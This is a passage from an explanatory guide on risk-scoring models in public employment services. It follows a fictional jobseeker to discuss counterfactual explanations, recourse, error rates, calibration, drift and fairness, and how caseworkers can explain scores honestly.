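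The caseworker in the conversation gives a reason of their own, about written German in job adverts, but tells Nadia where it comes from. She can then dispute it separately, for example by showing the caseworker adverts that don't ask for written German. If the caseworker had presented it as the model's reason, she might have asked the agency to correct data the model never used.

Caseworkers should be just as open when they disagree. If Nadia had a signed contract for a job starting in May, the caseworker could say, "The score is 35%, but I think that's too high, because it doesn't take your new job into account. I'm sending your contract to the reviewer today." If the caseworker only has a feeling that she will do well, they can tell her so, but should not promise that the reviewer will agree. A caseworker who has known Nadia for ten minutes may not have a view yet. "I don't know you well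 enough to say" is a better answer than "I agree", which would wrongly suggest that a person had assessed her and reached the same conclusion as the computer.

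## Turning a score into advice

Once Nadia knows why her score is 35%, she will probably ask what she could do differently. Her caseworker will want to know too; the Estonian caseworkers asked for a suggested next step beside each factor. The list of contributions seems to suggest that she should learn to write German, because "No written German" added 0.40 to her total, and ask for a lower salary, because her old salary added 0.20.

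But the list doesn't support either suggestion. The developers fitted the model to records of who stayed unemployed, and no record shows what would have happened to the same person with better German. The 0.40 means people without written German stayed on benefits more often than otherwise similar people who had it. The reason may have been their German or something the agency did not record, such as how many people they knew who could tell them about jobs.

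### What a driving licence is worth

Suppose an agency looks at 1,000 past jobseekers in a rural district. Of those with a driving licence, 74% found work within a year, compared with 50% of those without. A licence seems to raise the chance of finding work within a year by 24 percentage points. The table divides the same people by health.

| | With a licence | Without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | 400 of 500 found work (80%) | 78 of 100 found work (78%) |
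| Health problem | 42 of 100 found work (42%) | 120 of 300 found work (40%) |
| Everyone | 442 of 600 found work (74%) | 198 of 400 found work (50%) |

Among people in similar health, licence holders were only two points ahead. Health was a confounder, meaning that it affected both who could drive and who could work, and it accounted for most of the 24-point gap.

If the model has no information about health, it will attribute all 24 points to the licence. If a jobseeker with a health problem pays for lessons and passes the test, the model's estimate of their chances will rise from 50% to 74%, but their real chances will rise from 40% to 42% at best. Adding health to the model would correct this mistake, but the developers can't be sure they have included every confounder.

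The model can also make a driving licence look less useful than it is. For a client with a job offer from a firm that no bus reaches, a licence may be worth far more than two points.

### The score, the prospects and the possible

Answering Nadia's question therefore requires knowing whether a change would alter her score, whether it would alter her prospects, and whether she can make that change. The table assumes that she really cannot write German.

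| Change | Would it alter her score? | Would it alter her prospects? | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being six years younger | Yes, to 29% | Possibly | No |
| Learning to write German | Yes, to 27% | Probably, if the jobs she wants require it | Yes, but not before the programme starts |
| Asking for a lower salary | No, because the model uses her past salary | Unknown | Yes |
| Switching to an occupation with more vacancies | Yes, but to 43%, because she would have no experience in it | Possibly for the better | Yes |

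The last row is awkward for any agency that wants to base advice on scores. Switching occupations could help Nadia find work even though it would worsen her score.

### Counterfactuals and recourse

An agency can answer the question about the score with a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines this as a statement of which other values would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. Nadia's letter also contains a counterfactual explanation, because it gives the score she would have with written German.

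Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change. An agency can produce one by running the model again, without knowing what causes unemployment, so these explanations are easy to provide but unreliable as advice. "If you were six years younger, your score would be 29%" is correct, but a jobseeker can't act on it. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one to mention, and suggest offering several explanations that take account of what a person can change.

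Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not what to do to get there. It can also be wrong about how much they need to change. In their example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 would need a salary of $100,000 if their savings stayed the same. But if savings grow by 30% of any raise, a raise to $85,000 also increases their savings to $28,000, which is enough to get the loan.

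Changes in a jobseeker's life have knock-on effects too. A year of full-time language classes would improve Nadia's German, but it would also put another year between her and her last job. To calculate recourse properly, an agency would have to assume that:

- it knows which features affect which others, and by how much
- no unrecorded factor, such as health in the licence example, affects several of them at once
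- these relationships will not change
- the model will stay the same until the person has acted
- nothing changes except through the person's own actions.

The last three, which *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) describes as implicit in existing methods, are unrealistic for an employment service. Sweden adjusted its thresholds from time to time and then replaced the model, so a jobseeker who had spent a year working towards the old threshold could have missed the new one. Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal relationships are rarely known.

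Even if all these assumptions held, this kind of recourse would guarantee only a better score. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be let in but is just as likely to be infected. König and colleagues therefore recommend only actions that affect the real outcome. They point out that an organisation that promises people a better result for other actions commits itself to wrong predictions.

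They tested their method on artificial and partly artificial data. It works only if the causal knowledge behind it is correct, and no employment service knows the causes of unemployment well enough to calculate such recommendations for 57 features. A caseworker can still apply the principle by asking whether a suggestion would help the person find a job if the model did not exist.

### Should Nadia lower her expectations?

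Räz gives a fictitious example of advice based on an interpretable model. In the Swiss data, risk rises with insured income above 6,000 francs, so a caseworker might advise clients who earned more than that to lower their income expectations. This may be bad advice for clients who earned between 4,000 and 6,000 francs, because risk falls as income rises in that range. Räz assumes that insured income is closely related to what people expect to earn.

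For Nadia, who earned 6,800 francs, following this advice would not change the decision. Her insured income is based on her last job, so it stays the same whatever pay she asks for now. Even without the 0.20 it contributes, her risk would be 31%, and she would still have to attend the programme.

The advice might still get her a job sooner, but only if all of the following are true:

- Nadia is holding out for roughly her old salary.
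- People who earned more than 6,000 francs stay on benefits longer because they hold out for high pay, and not because their jobs are more specialised or their benefits are higher.
- Employers would hire her for a job that pays less, and would not worry that she will soon leave.
- She would find work enough sooner to make up for the lower pay. If she accepts 5,800 francs a month, she gives up 12,000 francs a year for as long as the difference lasts.

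The caseworker can check the first condition by asking the client. The curve provides no evidence for the third or fourth, and it casts some doubt on the second. If the curve showed the effect of expectations, a client who had earned 4,500 francs could shorten her unemployment by asking for more money. Räz does not suggest this, and few caseworkers would. People who earned 4,500 francs probably differ from those who earned 5,500 in other ways, such as their occupation or working hours. The same may be true of people who earned 5,500 and 6,800.

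An agency could test this advice before adopting it. Caseworkers would give it to a random half of the clients who had earned more than 6,000 francs, and the agency would compare how soon each half found work and what they were earning a year later. Until then, the caseworker can compare the salary Nadia is asking for with those in current adverts in her field. If hers is much higher, that is a good reason to discuss it, whatever she used to earn.

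### What to advise on each kind of feature

Karimi and colleagues sort features into three kinds: those that nobody can change, such as race; those that can change but not directly, such as a credit score; and those a person can change directly, such as a bank balance. A jobseeker's file also contains answers that only report what the person thinks. The table sorts some typical features, mostly from the Swiss data. Its examples of answers that report what a person thinks come from the Danish questionnaire.

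| Kind of feature | Examples | What a caseworker may advise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Age, past insured income, industry of the last employer | Checking that the entry is right, and looking for support that suits the person as they are |
| Slow to change | Education, written German, driving licence | A course or test, if the jobs the person wants require it and it is worth the time and money |
| Changeable | Search region, occupations sought, desired working hours, willingness to travel | A wider search, if there are suitable vacancies and the person would accept them |
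| Merely reported | How long the person expects to search, whether they think something makes it hard to find work | Answering honestly, and talking about the reasons for the answer |

Some entries belong in more than one row. "Willing to travel" describes a real change if the jobseeker would now accept a job an hour away, but only a different answer if she just ticks the box.

For many jobseekers, the features that contribute most to the score are all ones they can't change. If a letter lists only these, a woman might read that her age, her old salary and her last industry count against her, and may conclude that there is no point in looking for work.

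The agency could avoid this by listing only features Nadia can change, but that would misrepresent the reasons for her score. She would think her German mattered most, when her age contributed more. König and colleagues argue that an explanation for contesting a decision has to reflect the model, while advice has to be selective and reflect how the world works. The agency should therefore put reasons and advice under separate headings. The reasons would include Nadia's age, and the advice would list steps the caseworker has grounds to believe will help, including ones the model doesn't take into account.

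### Answers that please the model

Jobseekers can change their reported answers more easily than anything else in the score, but doing so helps them least. In Denmark, a jobseeker's forecast of how long she would need to find work could help put her in the risk group. Someone who knew this could do what researchers call gaming. She could give a shorter forecast and leave the group with the same prospects as before, or give a longer one to get more support.

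Advice aimed only at the score encourages gaming. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which people change whatever improves their score, the model's predictions become less accurate, the developers retrain it on the new data, and the old advice stops working. In the paper's mathematical analysis, repeated retraining eventually produces a stable model, provided people's reactions are not too strong. In tests on credit data, taking into account which features affect the outcome itself reduced the incentive to game. However, the method requires a map of causes and effects, which employment services don't have.

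An employment service could lose valuable information this way. Jobseekers' own forecasts can improve the predictions, as they did in the German comparison by van den Berg and colleagues, where the answers had no consequences for the jobseekers. An agency could ask the question only in the conversation with the caseworker and leave the answer out of any score that can make a programme compulsory, so Nadia would have little to gain from pretending to be confident.

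König and colleagues note that gaming a prediction may be justified if the prediction serves a morally questionable purpose. Someone who puts a CV online only so that France Travail's algorithm rates them as less suspicious could make that argument, and the CV might also lead to a job.

### Who benefits from a programme

Under the 30% rule, the agency sends people to a programme because of their risk, but a high risk doesn't mean the programme will help. Suppose the programme would lower Nadia's risk from 35% to 34%, and another client's from 25% to 15%. The agency would send Nadia and leave out the client who would benefit ten times as much. To choose well between them, it would need to estimate how much the programme would lower each client's risk.

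Such estimates are hard to make because the people who join programmes differ from those who do not. Goller, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed*, studied 302,626 unemployed welfare recipients in Germany, some of whom started one of three programmes in early 2010. Over the next three years, the men who took part averaged 250 days in regular employment, compared with 181 for the men who did not. But the men who took part had also worked 69 days more than the others in the five years before, so the later difference does not measure the programmes' effect.

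Goller and colleagues therefore compared people with similar work histories, households and local labour markets. They used a causal forest, which is related to the random forest but estimates a programme's effect instead of predicting who will find work. They dropped a fourth programme, internships in firms, after a placebo test suggested that hidden differences between participants and non-participants were distorting the comparison.

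All three remaining programmes increased employment on average. Placement services, in which private agencies look for vacancies for their clients, worked better than training in job applications or help with obstacles to employment. People with worse work histories generally gained more, which gives some support for prioritising those at high risk. Women gained more where the local labour market was good.

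Job centres assigned people to programmes no more effectively than a lottery would have. Reassigning people according to their estimated benefit would have increased the programmes' effects by 14% for those reassigned, but the method was too complex to read. A simple, transparent rule would have increased them by 6%. An agency might still prefer the simple rule, because the caseworker could give Nadia a reason that was about the programme, such as "people with a work history like yours have gained most from placement services".

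These estimates still assume that no important confounder is missing, although the unusually detailed records and the placebo test make that more credible. Most of the people studied had also been out of work for a long time, so the estimates may not apply to Nadia, who has just lost her job.

### Trials of personalised advice

*Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022) reports a randomised trial in north-west England in 2019 with 800 people who had been unemployed for more than five years on average. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets advice, so hidden differences between the groups tend to even out. When participants in the treatment group chose an occupation on a job-search website, the site suggested up to ten others, based on surveys of which jobs people move between and a database of occupations that need similar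 skills. The site also listed 18 in-demand occupations that required few skills.

The share of people who found a job lasting at least six months rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, as did the share who reached a set level of earnings. These were relative increases of 20% to 40%, at almost no cost per additional person. But the results were significant only at the 10% level, and fell just short of it when the researchers included about 600 eligible people who had never used the website. For Nadia's caseworker, a gain of this size means the advice is worth giving, but most people who get it will see no difference.

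Other trials suggest that advice works better when it names particular occupations:

- Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, sent messages suggesting alternative occupations to people looking for work in fields with few vacancies. Among unemployed people in the fields with lasting problems, employment, hours and income were 5% to 6% higher after 18 months.
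- Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, tested Bob Emploi, a French website that offers personalised coaching. The trial included 212,277 people and found no effect on employment over 18 months, although users felt better supported.

Ben Dhia and colleagues think digital coaching may need to include specific job recommendations to work. The trials differed in too many other ways to prove this, but it is a reason to prefer specific advice, such as "look at payroll jobs too", to general advice, such as "widen your search".

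A risk score can help decide who should get advice even if it can't supply the advice. Belot and colleagues describe a German trial in which more than 10,000 unemployed people received a brochure of general job-search tips. The brochure had a significant positive effect only on those at risk of long-term unemployment.

None of these trials tested advice based on the contributions to a risk score. Marta's total included 0.9 for her shrinking occupation, which is a good reason to discuss other kinds of work with her, but the evidence that changing occupation might help her comes from the trials. Her caseworker could show her two or three related occupations with more vacancies and explain that such suggestions have helped some people in her position.

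The agency should not send the same suggestions to every bookkeeper. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a Danish trial that gave jobseekers information about vacancies and recommended occupations to them. In regions where fewer than half of jobseekers received this advice, those who did worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more. The advice changed which vacancies people competed for, so it may achieve much less if everyone gets it. If every bookkeeper in Marta's region applies for the same payroll jobs, most of them will still be looking for work.

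## How often the scores are wrong, and how to say so

In March, the agency sends Nadia on a programme and explains that her age and her lack of written German raised her score to 35%. She starts a new job in April. The explanation is still correct, because those facts did raise her score and would have raised it by the same amount if she had stayed on benefits for a year.

A faithful explanation of a score supports a statement about the calculation, such as "The model gave you 35% because you are 52 and cannot write German." Anyone with the model can check that statement the same day. In a meeting, it is easy to slip into saying "You will be out of work for a year because you are 52," which the explanation does not support. That sentence makes a forecast, which nobody can check until the year is over, and claims that age is the cause, which may be wrong even if the forecast comes true.

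Suppose another jobseeker, Petra, has the same record as Nadia, and so got the same score and the same reasons, but is still on benefits the following March. The explanation did not include whatever made the difference between them, because the model had no data on it. To find out how often the scores are wrong, the agency has to compare many people's scores with what later happened to them.

### Errors per 1,000 jobseekers

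Räz chose a threshold that would flag 80% of the people who became long-term unemployed in the Swiss records. At that threshold, an agency would flag about 49% of all jobseekers as high-risk. The table applies these rates to 1,000 jobseekers, 200 of whom become long-term unemployed.

| | Become long-term unemployed | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 330 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 470 | 510 |
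| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 330 are false positives, people the model flagged who did not become long-term unemployed. The model classified 630 people correctly (160 + 470), so its accuracy is 63%. But only 160 of the 490 people it flagged, about a third, became long-term unemployed. A jobseeker who hears that she is high-risk and that the model is "63% accurate" may well think she has a 63% chance of long-term unemployment, nearly twice the actual rate among the people flagged.

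Accuracy is also a poor guide for the agency. If the agency flagged nobody, it would be right about 800 people out of 1,000 and could report an accuracy of 80% without finding anyone who needed help.

The model is wrong less often about the people it does not flag. Of those 510, only 40 (8%) become long-term unemployed. But these 40 may be the worst off, because they get no extra support and no letter that would prompt them to object.

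### How the threshold moves the errors

A higher threshold spares more people an unnecessary programme but misses more of those who need one. Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, show this using a British trial in which the government scored 1,085 unemployed people and followed them for twelve months. The government later decided not to use the tool. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, tested several models on 89,710 unemployment spells that began in Germany in 2016. The next table gives the British results and those of the best German model per 1,000.

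| Share flagged | Long-term unemployed | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Accuracy | Accuracy if nobody were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, top 8% | 84 | 27 | 53 | 57 | 89% | 92% |
| UK, top 30% | 84 | 59 | 241 | 25 | 73% | 92% |
| Germany, top 10% | 128 | 37 | 63 | 91 | 85% | 87% |
| Germany, top 25% | 128 | 74 | 176 | 54 | 77% | 87% |
| Switzerland, top 49% | 200 | 160 | 330 | 40 | 63% | 80% |

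The countries define long-term unemployment differently, so the table is better for comparing thresholds than for comparing models. In both the British and German data, lowering the threshold identifies many more of the people who need help but reduces accuracy. The additional people are lower-risk than those already flagged. In the British trial, widening the flagged group from 8% to 30% added 32 correct cases and 188 wrong ones per 1,000 people.

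Gallagher and Griffin object to the way agencies report these results. Published accuracy rates for the tools in OECD countries range from 60% to 86%, without an explanation of how they were calculated. From the few tests they could examine, Gallagher and Griffin think the figure is usually the share of long-term unemployed people that the tool found, which ignores false positives. On that measure, the British tool was 70% accurate when it flagged the top 30% of jobseekers by risk, although four in five of the people it flagged did not need help.

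They go too far in calling the tool "operationally useless". It flagged 326 of the 1,085 people and found 64 of the 91 who became long-term unemployed, whereas picking 326 at random would have found about 27. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the other 262 people it flagged, since an unnecessary phone call would do them little harm but an unnecessary three-month course might do more.

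Not all tools err mainly in this direction. In a test of an early Danish model that Gallagher and Griffin cite, about 271,000 high-risk classifications were right and 171,000 were wrong, but the model missed another 346,000 cases of long-term unemployment. Most of the people it flagged became long-term unemployed, but it missed more than half of all those who did. An agency therefore has to publish at least two figures: how many of the people its tool flags become long-term unemployed, and how many of the long-term unemployed the tool misses.

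A threshold also implies a judgement about how bad each error is. If an agency flags 100 people whose risk is exactly 30%, about 30 of them need the programme and 70 do not. If the agency thinks this is only just worth doing, it is treating one missed person as a little over twice as bad as one unnecessary place (70/30). With a threshold of 50%, it would be treating the two errors as equally bad. Nadia's agency chose 30% to match the number of places, so it may never have considered how bad each error is.

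### What 35% means for one person

The statement that about 35 in 100 people with Nadia's score become long-term unemployed is true only if the model is well calibrated. To check, the agency can take everyone who scored between 33% and 37% two years ago and count how many became long-term unemployed. The group needs to be fairly large, because with 400 people, chance alone could easily move the result from 35% to 31% or 39%.

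The AUC, which Räz used to compare models, cannot replace this check because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a software fault halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but Nadia's letter would show her risk as about 18%. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model that gave every Swiss jobseeker a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to support.

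Even a well-calibrated score depends on whom the model compares Nadia with. Suppose 1,000 past jobseekers had the same record as Nadia, and 350 of them became long-term unemployed. The agency then finds an old survey that asked these jobseekers whether they knew anyone who could tell them about jobs.

| | Number of people | Became long-term unemployed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew someone | 400 | 100 | 25% |
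| Knew nobody | 600 | 250 | 42% |
| Everyone with Nadia's record | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |

All three figures are correct. Nadia has a former colleague who is asking about a job for her, so a model that used this information would have given her 25% and left her below the threshold. The original model put her in a larger group, which doesn't make it faulty. The agency could keep adding details, such as her town or her last employer, but it would soon run out of past jobseekers who matched her. The 35% therefore describes a group that the developers created when they chose the features, and is not a fact about Nadia in the way that her age is.

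The choice of model also affects who is listed as high risk. Bach and colleagues used each of their models to list the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk. The random forest and the gradient boosting model were almost equally accurate, but only 65% of the cases on either list were on both, so about 21 in every 100 cases on one list were missing from the other. When the models listed the top 25%, about 10 in every 100 were missing. The lists from a plain logistic regression and a version that limits the size of the weights differed even more, but this is less surprising because the plain version was clearly less accurate.

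The two models built from decision trees relied most on age, while the two regressions relied more on various measures of past work and unemployment. An agency that switched from one type to the other might therefore give the same jobseeker a similar score for different reasons. Both explanations could be faithful to their own models, so neither is enough to establish what is holding the person back.

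### Scores that go out of date

A model can also become less reliable when the labour market or the benefit rules change. Researchers call this drift. In the Swiss data, the share of people who became long-term unemployed was 20% in the years Räz used for developing the models and 18.3% in the last two years of records, under the same definition. If everyone's odds had fallen to match, a person with Nadia's record would have had a risk of roughly 33%, but an old model would still have given her 35%. That difference would not have changed the decision about her, but it would have changed the decision about someone with a score of 31%.

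Most of the Swiss models also became slightly worse at ranking people each year, even though Räz always trained them on the year just before the test. Retraining a model every year may not fully prevent this decline. One model's ranking got much worse in the final year for reasons Räz could not establish, and he recommends continuous monitoring.

In Germany, training the models on six years of records rather than only the latest year made little difference. That is reassuring for ordinary years, but the records ran from 2010 to 2016 and included no major economic crisis. Bach and colleagues say they can only speculate about how the models would perform in something like the pandemic. A model trained in 2019 would have had no basis for giving a hotel receptionist with steady work a high risk score in the spring of 2020. The explanation shown to her caseworker would have listed her good work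 record but not the hotel closures.

The score can also change the outcome. If the agency uses it to place people on a programme, the model will look less accurate the more effective the programme is. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% risk of long-term unemployment, and the agency sends them all on a programme that halves their risk. Then 20 become long-term unemployed instead of 40. Anyone who checks the records will count 80 false positives, although 20 of those people avoided long-term unemployment because of the programme.

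If the developers then retrained the model on these records, it would give similar people a score of 20%. That is below the 30% threshold, so they would no longer get the programme and their risk would go back to 40%. To avoid this, the agency has to record who received help and estimate the risk using data on people who did not. Sweden's random assignment to Prepare and Match makes such an estimate possible.

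A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In the Fribourg trial, some of the short forecasts were probably right partly because a caseworker saw them and met the jobseeker again sooner.

### Whom the errors affect

Räz compared jobseekers aged 15 to 29, 30 to 44 and 45 to 65, and found that at the Swiss threshold, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged rose with age. He had expected this, because the risk of long-term unemployment also rises with age.

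A well-calibrated model can produce this inequality. If every older jobseeker has a risk of 35% and every younger one a risk of 20%, an agency with a threshold of 30% flags all the older people and is wrong about 65 in every 100 of them. It flags none of the younger people, so it has no false positives among them, but it misses 20 in every 100. The scores are right for both groups, yet the older people who are wrongly flagged have to attend programmes they do not need, while the younger people who are missed go without help.

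Räz evened out the errors by giving each age group its own threshold. The share of long-term unemployed people that the model caught fell from 80% to 66%, so it missed 68 people per 1,000 jobseekers instead of 40. Evening out the errors explains only part of this drop, because his method also looked for the best balance between flagging people at risk and not flagging the others, without trying to keep the share caught at 80%. Overall accuracy rose, which is only possible if the model flagged fewer than about 435 people per 1,000 instead of 490. With fewer flags, it would probably have missed more people even if the errors had stayed unequal.

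Separate thresholds would also change what the agency has to explain. If the threshold were 40% for people over 45 and 22% for people under 30, Nadia would not have to attend with a score of 35%, but a 25-year-old with a score of 24% would. The 25-year-old's letter would have to give the threshold for their age and the reason for it, and an age-based threshold is harder to defend in a sentence than one rule for everyone.

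Origin can matter even when a model does not use it. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, Desiere and Struyven (2020) tested a model developed by the Flemish employment service. At its most accurate threshold, jobseekers of foreign origin who went on to find a job were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Flemish model left out origin but used features that go with it, such as language skills. It was more accurate than a simple rule, but also more unequal.

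In their own German audit, Kern and colleagues examined whom the models selected, not how often the models were wrong. They left gender and nationality out of the models and compared three rules for choosing people. The table gives the results for gradient boosting.

| Whom the agency selects | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|
| The 10% with the highest risk | 6 percentage points less likely to be selected |
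| The 25% with the highest risk | 12 points less likely |
| The 50% in the middle | 23 points more likely |

Non-Germans were about two percentage points less likely to become long-term unemployed, so the rules for high-risk cases exaggerated a real difference. The rule for the middle group, which resembles Austria's plan to concentrate support on people with medium chances, reversed that difference. All the rules used the same scores, and a non-German jobseeker's explanation would have been the same whether or not the agency selected them.

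Which group the agency treats better depends on what it does with the people it selects, so the three rules alone cannot show this. Under the rules for high-risk cases, non-Germans lose out if the agency offers the people it selects a useful course, but are better off if it checks those people's job search more strictly. The slides on the Flemish model in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* also distinguish between supporting and monitoring jobseekers.

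As the Flemish and German models show, leaving out a sensitive feature does not prevent such differences. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) describes an alternative that two economists tried on the American profiling system. Developers keep the feature while they train the model, so that the model does not attribute the feature's effect to other features, but give everyone the average value when they calculate the scores. In the American example, the share of black jobseekers in the high-risk group fell from 22% to 16%, and the predictions became somewhat less accurate.

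Nadia cannot detect any of this from her own explanation. It shows that her age raised her score by 0.60, which is a reason to ask how the model scores older people. But past outcomes could fully justify the 0.60, or it could be much too high. A Flemish jobseeker of foreign origin would not have had that clue, because origin was not on the list. Only the agency, or an auditor with access to its records, can count the errors for a whole group.

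### Why use scores at all?

Whether this many errors is acceptable depends partly on what the agency would do without the model. Van Landeghem and colleagues compare three ways of labelling 33.8% of new Flemish jobseekers as likely to be unemployed for more than six months. A lottery classified 50.2% of jobseekers correctly, a rule that labelled everyone with little education as high-risk classified 58.0% correctly, and the employment service's model classified 66.0% correctly. They call the improvement over a lottery modest, though the model's gain over the education rule was about 8 percentage points, similar to the rule's gain over the lottery.

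American models performed less well. Researchers there used a measure that is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect model:

effectiveness = 1 − (100 − y) / (100 − x)

Here x is the percentage of all claimants who use up their benefits, and y is the percentage among those with the highest scores. In a large review of different states' models, the best reached about 0.25 and the worst less than 0.1. If 20% of claimants use up their benefits, 0.25 means that 40 in every 100 people with the highest scores do so, and 0.1 means 28 in every 100. In this example, the best models find twice as many of these claimants as random selection would, but most of the people they pick would not have used up their benefits.

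It is less clear that models predict better than caseworkers. Bach and colleagues had no forecasts from German caseworkers for comparison, but they expect a model would do better, partly because simple statistical rules have outperformed human judgement in decades of psychological research. They also cite the original report on the Fribourg trial, but Arni and Körtner's later analysis of that trial favoured the caseworkers. The German comparison by van den Berg and colleagues found neither clearly better.

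Even if the model is better, improving it further may not be the best use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) divides the gain from having capacity to help more people by the gain from better prediction. Both gains are measured by the share of the worst-off that the agency reaches. If the result is 2, the agency should prefer extra capacity unless it costs more than twice as much as better prediction.

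One of their illustrations starts with a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes and an agency that can help 20% of people. The agency then either doubles its capacity or improves the model until it explains 45%. For 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 200 are the worst-off, their formula gives these results:

| | Places | Worst-off people reached | Places that go to others |
|---|---|---|---|
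| Starting point | 200 | 87 | 113 |
| Twice the capacity | 400 | 138 | 262 |
| Better model | 200 | 109 | 91 |

Doubling the capacity reaches 51 more of the worst-off, about 2.3 times the 22 more reached by improving the model. The researchers find that, in general, better prediction helps most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most existing systems explain around 20%, where extra capacity usually achieves more. The formula assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve, but the researchers report that their findings also held for the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

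The calculation also assumes that a false positive does no harm. That is reasonable for an extra meeting that people can decline, but not for Nadia, who has to attend. Doubling the number of compulsory places would raise the number of people sent on a programme they don't need from 113 to 262, whereas a better model would reduce it to 91. An agency could therefore use this result to argue for more voluntary places, but not to dismiss complaints about accuracy if it wants to expand compulsory programmes.

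In a follow-up, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about general rules. They conclude that the best investment depends on an agency's current capacity, data and costs, and they provide software that lets an agency work this out from its own records. They also include improving the quality of the help among the possible investments. If an employment service's programme barely works, improving it may matter more than finding the right people or finding more of them.

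### Telling the jobseeker

The Austrian interviews suggest that jobseekers may not ask how often the scores are wrong, so the agency has to raise the subject itself. The answer is useful to jobseekers because many are too optimistic about finding work, and Van Landeghem and colleagues point out that this optimism affects how they search.

There is little evidence on which wording works best for jobseekers, though the Slovenian pilot is a warning against graphs. To keep people from taking a forecast as a promise, a letter can give both halves of it, the 35 people and the 65, as Nadia's already does. The agency could add a short passage on what the figure leaves out:

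> Nobody can tell from your score whether you will be one of the 35 or one of the 65. The model has no information about your health, the people you know or how you come across in an interview. It learned from people who registered between 2022 and 2024, so it does not reflect changes in the job market since then. Of the 20 other models we tried that are about equally accurate, 14 put your risk at 30% or more and 6 put it lower.

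The last paragraph is the most likely to confuse people, but also the most likely to help Nadia if she asks for a review. An agency that has not built other models should leave the paragraph out rather than replace it with a remark that "all models have limitations", which gives her nothing to act on.

The letter should not call Nadia "high-risk", because most people with her score do not become long-term unemployed. It should not give the model's overall accuracy either, because that figure also covers hundreds of people the model did not flag. The agency can test the new passage as it tests the rest of the letter, by asking readers how many out of 100 people with Nadia's score will be on benefits for the whole year. Readers who answer 63, or who say that Nadia will be on benefits all year, have misunderstood the passage.

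### Telling the caseworker

Nadia's caseworker sees hundreds of scores a year and needs to know where they tend to be wrong. The agency could put the figures for different groups on one page. The figures in this table are fictional.

| In last year's records | Under 30 | 30 to 44 | 45 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 people with scores of 30% to 40%, how many became long-term unemployed? | 34 | 35 | 36 |
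| Out of 100 people who did not become long-term unemployed, how many did we flag? | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Out of 100 people who did become long-term unemployed, how many did we miss? | 45 | 25 | 10 |

The top row shows that scores in Nadia's range are about right for people of her age. A caseworker who sees only the middle row may wrongly conclude that the model is too pessimistic about older people and mentally reduce her 35%. The model wrongly flags more older people because more of them have scores above 30%. If the agency finds this unfair, it has to change the threshold or make the programme voluntary, and a caseworker can do neither by adjusting one person's score. If the top row had shown 20 instead of 36 for people over 45, the caseworker would have had a good reason to doubt Nadia's score.

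The page should also describe situations in which the scores have recently been unreliable. For example, the model may have overestimated the risk for seasonal workers last winter, or may not yet reflect the closure of a large local factory. In a meeting, a caseworker can ask Nadia whether any of these situations applies to her. The agency has to update the page whenever it retrains the model or moves the threshold, because the old error rates will no longer apply.
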